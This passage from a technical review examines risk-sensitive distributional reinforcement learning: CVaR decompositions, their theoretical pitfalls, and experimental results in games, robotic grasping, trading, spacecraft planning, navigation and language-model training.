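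Learning all these entries takes less experience than Lim and Malik feared. The threshold has no effect on how the environment responds to an action, so after one transition the agent can calculate the next threshold for every point on the grid and update them all. Muni and colleagues prove that the resulting Q-learning method converges if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes decrease suitably. They tested it on a gridworld with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for each crater. Agents with a small α took a longer route that avoided craters. The learned policies closely matched those computed from the known dynamics, except near α = 0.5 to 0.6, where the preferred route changes. Muni and colleagues did not test the method with neural networks.

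### Keeping the whole history

Trajectory Q-Learning uses the full history of states and actions instead of a threshold. Its critic predicts the return of the entire episode, including reward already collected. Zhou and colleagues, who proposed the method, state that it converges to the optimal policy for every distortion risk measure, including those that are not spectral, and that it outperformed existing methods on grid and continuous control tasks.

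Their analysis mainly concerns deterministic transitions, and the history does not record rewards. This affects their example, in which an agent chooses twice between a certain −5 and a gamble that pays 100 or −10. If the agent gambles first, it still treats the result as unknown when it makes the second choice. At level 0.1, gambling again gives the whole episode a CVaR of 79, while taking the −5 gives −15, so the agent gambles again.

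Ranking actions by the CVaR of this distribution would not work if the transitions revealed the result. In Lim and Malik's main example, the agent knows from reaching the second state that the first reward was 0, so it would compare the certain 0.05 with the gamble alone and choose wrongly. Adding a known past reward to every return never changes a CVaR ranking, so the agent must also compare the total with a reference value, such as a threshold, or change the risk level it applies.

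### Tracking a risk level instead

Several methods put the risk level in the state. They build on the earlier description of CVaR as the lowest mean that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities. If the adversary multiplies the probability of a next state x′ by ξ(x′), the level that applies there becomes αξ(x′):

CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ p(x′) ξ(x′) CVaR_{αξ(x′)}(Z given x′)

The factors ξ must average 1 and cannot exceed 1/α. In Lim and Malik's main example, the adversary makes the second state certain by choosing ξ = 1/0.3 for that state. This raises the level from 0.2 to 2/3, the level at which the agent should judge the gamble.

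Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that an agent could plan this way by choosing the best action for every state and risk level. This is attractive because a risk level always lies between 0 and 1, while a threshold can be any number. Many later methods adopted the idea.

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail for choosing one. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In state 1, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. State 2 always pays 10. With the certain 0, the worst half of episodes averages 0. With the gamble, it averages

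(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the risk-level method computes 4 because it lets the agent choose its action after seeing how the adversary has changed the probabilities. A real policy must be fixed beforehand. The adversary's best response to the method's agent is to put a probability of 0.6 on state 1, where the risk level becomes 0.6. Both actions then score 0, so an arbitrary tie-break decides whether the agent actually gets 0 or −14. A finer grid of risk levels does not fix these problems.

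Hau and colleagues show that the approach does work for value-at-risk, which uses a single quantile, because its formula takes a maximum over the ways of dividing up the risk level, and two maximisations can be done in either order. They add that their result does not affect methods that track past reward.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain that the computed value can exceed the policy's true CVaR but is never below it. The two are equal only if every stage of an episode can be assigned risk levels so that these levels agree with both the worst case over complete episodes and the actions the policy takes at those levels.

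They also show that a better algorithm would not completely fix the approach. In a variant with three actions in one state, the best action is different for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. But all three optimal policies reach that state with a running risk level of 0.5, so a rule based on the state and the running level prescribes the same action for all three.

Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level α, and describe reward tracking as limited to one level at a time. The methods of Muni and colleagues and of Ávila Pires and colleagues do not have this limit. Once the agent has a threshold, its best action no longer depends on α, so a critic that covers all thresholds works for every risk level. Changing α only requires a new starting threshold.

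## What restricted ranges do in experiments

Researchers who apply restricted ranges to practical tasks rarely track past reward. Most use risk-greedy selection, which does not guarantee a better CVaR for the whole episode, so only experiments can show how a range changes an agent's behaviour in a given task.

With an accurate critic and enough training, a risk-neutral agent has the highest possible mean return, so a cautious agent can at best equal it. If a cautious agent has a higher mean, the restricted range probably helped it learn or offset an error in its critic. Evidence about risk has to come from the worst episodes or from counts of failures such as collisions, and many studies report neither.

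### Atari games

In 2018, Dabney and colleagues trained implicit quantile networks on six Atari games with two cautious settings, one risk-seeking setting and the CPW curve, and compared their mean scores. Both cautious agents scored much higher than the neutral one on *Asterix* and *Assault*. The more cautious of the two, CVaR(0.1), scored somewhat lower than the neutral agent on *Qbert* and *Space Invaders*. The risk-seeking agent, Wang(1.5), scored well below the neutral one on three of the six games, although the researchers had expected risk-seeking to improve exploration.

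They did not determine the cause, but suggested that caution might serve as a rule of thumb for staying alive, and surviving longer earns more points in many games. Discounting could add to this effect. The agents train on discounted returns, in which distant rewards hardly count, while every point counts equally in the final score. A risk-neutral agent may therefore take risks for quick points and lose many more points later.

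The test did not measure the worst games, so it does not show whether the cautious agents improved their CVaR. Lim and Malik's risk-greedy agent had a worse mean and CVaR than a neutral one on *Asterix*, so the benefit of caution on that game may depend on the risk level and training details.

### Robotic grasping

Bodnar and colleagues trained robot arms to pick objects out of a bin using camera images. Each episode gives a reward of 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one, with a penalty of 0.01 per time step. In simulation, the agents learned by practising, with five runs per setting. The agents for the real robots learned from 559,642 recorded episodes, and each then made 210 attempts across seven robots.

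| Setting | Attitude | Success in simulation | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang(0.75) | risk-seeking | 89.8% | 78.1% |
| Full range | neutral | 92.8% | 82.0% |
| CVaR(0.25) | cautious | 93.3% | not tested |
| CVaR(0.4) | cautious | 93.8% | 85.2% |
| Wang(−0.75) | cautious | 94.2% | 87.6% |
| Pow(−2) | cautious | 95.0% | 83.8% |

Every cautious setting beat the neutral one, and the risk-seeking setting did worse. In simulation, Pow(−2) led by several times the variation between runs. On the real robots, Wang(−0.75) made about 12 more successful grasps than the neutral agent, but the standard error of that difference is about 7, so chance could explain it. Learning a distribution at all mattered more than the attitude to risk. QT-Opt, the earlier system that predicts only the mean, succeeded in 70% of its attempts.

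The settings also changed how the robots moved. The cautious agents tended to readjust the gripper or push objects into easier positions before grasping. The CVaR(0.4) agent dropped badly held objects so that it could grasp them again, mostly after picking them out of a corner of the bin. With paper cup sleeves, which are hard to grasp, cautious agents often kept looking for an ideal position and never attempted a grasp.

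A related problem occurred in simulation, where the success rate of CVaR(0.25) fluctuated during training because the agent tended to end episodes immediately. Doing so returns 0, while a failed attempt returns slightly less because of the time penalty. If at least a quarter of attempts fail, the worst quarter of returns are all failures, so stopping scores higher. The agent therefore prefers to try only if its critic predicts a success rate above about 75%, a rate it can reach only with practice. At α = 0.4, the required rate is about 60%.

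Bodnar and colleagues also counted gripper fingers that broke off in forceful contacts. The three cautious agents lost one finger between them, three neutral agents (including QT-Opt) lost eight, and the single risk-seeking agent lost four. These counts are too small for firm conclusions, as the researchers say, but they are the study's most direct evidence of safer behaviour.

The reward contains no penalty for a broken finger. Forceful contacts presumably also make a grasp more likely to fail, so an agent that avoids failed grasps avoids some of the damage. A restricted range protects only against harms that lower the return, and a designer cannot count on every harm doing so.

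### Agents that learn together

Lyu and Amato found the opposite attitude useful. In one of their tasks, agents on a small grid receive a reward of 1 if they all reach a moving target at the same time, and 0 otherwise. Each agent learns separately and cannot see what the others intend. Going to the target can therefore look like a bad action just because a partner acted at random. If five agents each explore with probability 0.1, at least one explores in 41% of steps.

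When agents learn together, one that averages all its returns may settle on a poor policy that it cannot improve unless its partners change too. The best returns show what an action is worth when the partners cooperate, so an agent that uses the upper part of the distribution is more likely to keep trying that action. But high returns can also come from luck in the environment, and an agent that always uses the upper part will mistake this luck for the effect of cooperation. Lyu and Amato therefore reduce the agent's risk-seeking during training.

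The experiment used a version of the task where a move goes wrong 30% of the time, with 20 training runs per method. Both the Wang map and CVnaR, the paper's upper-tail range, helped the paper's main method reach optimal behaviour sooner. A plain implicit quantile network did poorly, but with a fixed upper range it outperformed LDQN, an earlier method for cooperating agents.

The Wang result is clearer evidence than the CVaR result for a risk attitude that fades during training. Lyu and Amato set the parameter η equal to the exploration rate, and as it falls, the Wang map approaches neutrality. Their CVaR formula is misprinted and, as written, does not approach neutrality. In both cases, the gain is in how quickly and reliably the team learns a task, not in how often the final policy achieves exceptional returns.

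### Trading natural gas futures

Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether α works as an adjustable control. Their agents trade contracts for future delivery of gas on the main Dutch market, using daily data from 2017 to 2022. An agent can hold up to ten contracts, betting on either a rise or a fall in price, and can change its position by at most three contracts a day. Each episode lasts five trading days and starts with no position. The reward is the position multiplied by the next price change, divided by the recent standard deviation of price changes.

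The researchers trained three kinds of distributional agent at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, along with risk-neutral versions, and tested them on four separate periods of 90 calendar days. They called a state risky if the agent held at least seven contracts while the market was unusually volatile. The table gives the average share of risky states, relative to a policy that always takes the largest position, and the average profit before transaction costs.

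| α | Risky states, implicit quantile network | Profit | Risky states, QR-DQN | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (neutral) | 60.7% | 666 | 50.1% | 681 |
| 0.9 | 58.3% | 757 | 57.3% | 752 |
| 0.7 | 44.8% | 684 | 66.8% | 873 |
| 0.5 | 31.8% | 357 | 66.8% | 688 |
| 0.3 | 12.9% | 266 | 60.4% | 934 |
| 0.1 | 21.4% | 209 | 64.1% | 671 |

Each reduction in α except the last made the implicit quantile network more cautious and usually less profitable. QR-DQN showed no clear pattern in either caution or profit.

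The implicit quantile network responded more abruptly than the averages show, often either investing fully or not trading at all. At α = 0.1, its share of risky states was 0% in three test periods and 85.7% in the other, where the neutral version had only 57.1%. Its profit in those three periods was exactly zero, so it almost certainly never held a position. Such zeros appear in six of the twelve combinations of test period and α at levels of 0.5 and below.

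The way CVaR scales helps to explain this. Doubling a position doubles every profit and loss, so it doubles the CVaR as well. If holding one contract has a positive score, holding ten has a score ten times as high, and if the score is negative, holding nothing is better. Lowering α raises the standard that a trade must meet, but does not favour a moderate position over a large one. (The limit of three contracts a day only slows the agent down.)

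For normally distributed profits, a trade needs a mean above 0.8 standard deviations to have a positive score at α = 0.5, and above 1.75 at α = 0.1. A forecast that good over a few days is hardly plausible in a futures market. In the period when the most cautious agent mostly held large positions, its critic had probably learned a distribution that was too favourable or too narrow. A small α does not protect against this kind of error.

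One possible reason why QR-DQN did not respond to α is noise. Hêche and colleagues report a single figure for each test period and don't show how much results varied between training runs. Their percentages are all consistent with counts out of only 28, 15, 40 and 31 states. The neutral QR-DQN seems more cautious than the other versions mainly because of one period, in which 5% of its states were risky. Without that period, its average is 65%, in the middle of the other versions' range of 57% to 72%.

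Differences in training may also matter. The neutral and cautious versions of QR-DQN had different network layers and batch sizes as well as different values of α. The researchers tuned the cautious versions at α = 0.7 and used the same settings at every other level of α.

The critic itself could be the cause. If it predicts distributions that are much too narrow, every range gives almost the same score and α hardly affects the choice. Its predicted quantiles could also be out of order. Comparing them with the returns the agents received would help separate these explanations from noise.

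The third agent, C51, became more cautious overall. Its share of risky states fell from 42.8% in the neutral version to 13.9% at α = 0.1, though it jumped back up to 34.6% at α = 0.3. As described earlier, its printed CVaR formula counts too much probability at the α-quantile, so a guaranteed return of 1 would score 10 at α = 0.1. If the program followed the formula, this error could have distorted the agent's choices.

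Neutral agents also differed widely in this measure of caution. For DQN with prioritised replay, which predicts only means and revisits surprising experiences more often, 27.4% of states were risky, a smaller share than for the implicit quantile network at α = 0.5. Holding small positions in volatile markets is therefore weak evidence of a cautious attitude. The study also does not report the average of the worst episodes, which CVaR is meant to improve.

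### A task where the risk measure hardly mattered

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization and Distributional Update for Mimicking Observations with Adequate Exploration*, trained simulated robots to imitate an expert's movements without seeing which actions the expert took. A second network learned to tell the expert's movements from the robot's, and its output served as the reward. On three walking and hopping tasks, with ten training runs each, they compared a neutral agent with five settings they classed as risk-averse and three they classed as risk-seeking. All nine performed about equally well.

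This is to be expected if the tasks involve little risk. Their simulated physics is essentially deterministic, so most of the randomness comes from the agent's own choice of actions. The study measured average returns, so it would also have missed any difference in rare falls.

One of the five risk-averse settings was CPW(0.71), which is used here as a distortion function and is not clearly cautious in that role. The Wang settings are also distortion functions, not sampling maps, so their signs are the opposite of those in the grasping study.

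### Spacecraft and wind farms

*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) measures the lower tail directly. A spacecraft starts at one of five satellites and inspects as many of the other four as it can reach in 25 days. A safe inspection always returns the satellite's value, which is between 1 and 4. A risky inspection adds 2.5 to that value if it succeeds but returns −8 if it fails, which happens 15% of the time. For a satellite worth 2.5, a risky inspection returns 3.05 on average, compared with 2.5 for a safe one.

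The agent learns 200 quantiles for each action, but does not use a fraction range. It scores an action by the mean of the quantiles minus λ times their variance. For the satellite worth 2.5, the safe inspection scores higher if λ is above about 0.026. A CVaR agent would also choose it at any α below 0.78. The table shows the results over 4,000 test missions, averaged over three training runs for the learned policies.

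| Policy | Mean return | Variance | 0.1-quantile of returns | Chance of a negative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of target | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| Neutral (λ = 0) | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

Behaviour changed in the intended direction on every measure of risk. But the most cautious agent's mean return was about a quarter lower than the neutral agent's, and lower than that of random choice. Some risk remains partly because the spacecraft has to continue as long as it can reach another satellite, even if the only one left is risky.

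The task is small enough to compute the best possible trade-off between mean and variance by listing every order of visits. The learned policies had 94% to 96% of the highest mean available at their variance. At almost the same variance, they had a 7.5% chance of a negative total, against 11.6% for the computed optimum. The computed optimum minimises a variance that includes differences between missions with rich and poor targets, while the agent penalises only the uncertainty that remains in its current mission. The plan with the best mean for a given overall variance therefore does not necessarily have the lowest chance of a negative total.

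A variance penalty, unlike a restricted fraction range, can also make an agent reject an action that never returns less than the alternative. Suppose one action always returns 2, and another returns 2 or 12 with equal probability. No fraction range would score the second action lower. But its variance is 25, so at λ = 0.3 it scores 7 − 0.3 × 25 = −0.5, and the agent picks the certain 2. This weakness matters less in Abdin's task, where only a failed inspection gives a negative reward.

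In *Every minute counts*, Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026) control the output of a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm in a simulation based on real Belgian data. A wind farm sells its electricity in advance and later pays or receives an imbalance price for any difference between its promised and actual output. If the grid has too much power, this price can become negative, and the farm then earns money by producing less than it promised.

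A farm this large can change the price itself. If it cuts its output too far, the surplus becomes a shortage and the price can turn positive. For example, a farm that delivers 25 megawatt-hours less than promised earns €1,000 at a price of −€40, but pays €1,500 at a price of €60. Agents that optimised a risk measure such as CVaR caused 16% to 27% fewer of these overshoots than the neutral agent, with similar cost savings. The restricted range probably helped because overshoots turn gains into penalties, which appear in the lower part of the return distribution.

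### Fixed and changing ranges

A designer can fix the range, as in most of these studies. If the user can state an acceptable failure rate, the designer can train agents at several settings, measure how often they fail and pick the setting that meets the requirement. Abdin proposes this for choosing λ. The designer then doesn't have to predict what a given α will do, which the gas trading results suggest is hard, but must still test again if the task changes.

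The range can also vary during training, as in Lyu and Amato's schedule. Zhang and colleagues describe other methods that give the agent a different risk level in each training episode. Some of these methods provide the level as an input to the agent's networks. The designer can later select a level without retraining. These agents gain experience with both cautious and bold behaviour, but the level usually stays the same throughout an episode.

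Another option is to adapt α to the situation after training. One rule for ships and drones lowers α as the nearest obstacle gets closer. ART-IQN, a 2022 method for very small drones, instead sets α from a forecast based on the spread of the lower part of the predicted return distribution. CVaR already falls as that part spreads out, so adjusting α to the same spread counts it twice. Errors in the critic also affect both the score and the risk level. Automatic Risk Adaptation, the method by Schubert and colleagues described earlier, avoids this by using a separate network to measure how unfamiliar a state is.

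None of these rules follows from the CVaR of the whole episode. In Lim and Malik's main example, the right α rises from 0.2 to 2/3 after a bad first step, because the episode is already among the worst. A rule that lowers α whenever danger increases can lower it in such a case. The user may still want this, for instance if a collision is unacceptable no matter how the episode has gone so far.

### The worst case over many weightings

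PAIQN, the November 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues, does not select a range at all. At deployment, it looks up 64 evenly spaced quantiles for each action and searches for the weights that make the action look worst:

score = min over w of Σ wₖθₖ, subject to Σ wₖ log(64wₖ) ≤ ρ

Here θₖ is the k-th quantile, and the weights wₖ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The sum in the constraint measures how far the weights are from equal. At ρ = 0 the weights must be equal, so the agent is risk-neutral. If the constraint is binding, each weight is proportional to exp(−λθₖ), so weights fall smoothly as returns rise. The program finds λ by trial and error, which takes about 12 milliseconds.

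The researchers compared this rule with others on a simulated boat that must reach a goal among ten obstacles and eight invisible vortices. They applied the rules to an ordinary implicit quantile network and to the critic that PAIQN had trained. Collisions in the table include leaving the permitted area.

| Rule at deployment | Success, ordinary network | Success, PAIQN critic | Collisions, PAIQN critic |
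|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR(0.25) | 17.3% | 8.7% | 90.7% |
| CVaR(0.5) | 43.3% | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| CVaR(0.75) | 67.3% | 81.3% | 18.0% |
| Neutral | 73.3% | 82.7% | 18.0% |
| α set by obstacle distance | 74.0% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| α set by predicted spread (ART-IQN's rule) | 65.3% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Worst-case weights | – | 86.7% | 13.3% |

The most cautious range, CVaR(0.25), produced the most dangerous behaviour. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its discarding three quarters of the distribution. The training may also be responsible, because both critics learned mainly from neutral or nearly neutral choices, and a very cautious boat soon reaches states that were rare in training. This would fit the results from the easiest version of the task, where the few successful trips with PAIQN's critic and CVaR(0.25) took 146 seconds on average, compared with 34 for neutral scoring.

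The adaptive rules did not help much either. Setting α by distance gained one success in 150 trials with the ordinary network and lost four with PAIQN's critic, although the same kind of rule had reduced collisions in the RQIQN experiments. ART-IQN's rule did worse than neutral scoring with both critics.

The worst-case rule did best, but it is much less cautious than its name suggests. For small ρ, the score is approximately the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. At the boat's setting of ρ = 0.005, the rule subtracts only a tenth of a standard deviation. For normally distributed returns, this is about as cautious as CVaR at level 0.95, and much less cautious than any CVaR setting in the table. In the running example, actions A, B and C would score 5, about 5.7 and about 4.3, so the agent would choose B, as a risk-neutral agent would. A fairer comparison would include CVaR at a level near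 0.95, because the advantage may come from mild caution rather than the search over weightings.

In the easier versions of the boat task, the worst-case rule's lead over neutral scoring was smaller, at 1.3 and 3.3 percentage points. The researchers also tested a simulated indoor drone with only four distance sensors. They used ρ = 0.0001, which subtracts about 0.014 standard deviations. As one would expect from such a small subtraction, the success rates were almost the same, at 84.3% for the worst-case rule and 84.0% for neutral scoring.

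The drone results also show why success and safety need separate measures. The ordinary network with its best fixed level, α = 0.5, reached the goal in 70.2% of trials and collided in 6.2%. PAIQN with worst-case weights reached the goal much more often but also collided slightly more often, in 7.0% of trials, so it mainly reduced the number of trials that ended in neither. PAIQN's critic had its lowest collision rate, 5.2%, when obstacle distance set α, but it then reached the goal in only 75.7% of trials. A user who cares most about avoiding collisions might prefer that setting.

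The designer still has to choose ρ, and Zhang and colleagues select it on separate validation layouts. A value chosen for good test performance may compensate for errors in the critic or for differences between training and deployment, rather than represent anyone's attitude to risk.

### Asking the user

If the range is meant to express a person's preferences, the designer can ask that person. The 2026 method by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, infers a distortion function from a series of choices between portfolios. If that function has an inverse, an agent could use the inverse as its sampling map.

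But the questions concern final outcomes, so an agent that applies the elicited function again in every state may make choices over the whole episode that the person would reject, as in Lim and Malik's example. The function is probably better suited to a method that scores complete episodes. The reward must also measure what the person cares about, since an attitude elicited with questions about money may not apply to a mixture of travel time and collision penalties.

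### Quantile ranges in language-model training

RiskPO, a 2025 method, applies quantile ranges to the training of language models on problems with checkable answers. Standard methods raise the average reward of the model's answers. RiskPO instead gives more weight to the lower ranges of the reward distribution, so that hard problems influence training more. It works directly with the rewards of sampled answers and has no critic that predicts return distributions.

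If each answer earns a reward of 1 or 0, a lower range can leave the model with nothing to learn from. If the model answers 60% of problems correctly and trains only on the worst 30% of rewards, those rewards are all zeros, and they would still be zeros if the success rate rose to 65%. RiskPO therefore groups several problems into a bundle. With five independent problems per bundle and one point for each correct answer, the same improvement would raise the average of the worst 30% of totals from 1.68 to 2.02, giving the model a useful signal.

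Like the earlier methods, this one averages over a range of quantiles and can ignore informative results outside that range. The conflict between the episode and its later states does not arise in the same way, because the method scores complete answers. The risk attitude also has a different meaning here, because a low reward often indicates a hard problem rather than bad luck after a risky choice. Emphasising low rewards therefore directs effort towards hard problems but does not necessarily make the model cautious. With a quantile critic, the designer can adjust the attitude after training by choosing another range, but that is not possible here because the weighting has already shaped the model itself.
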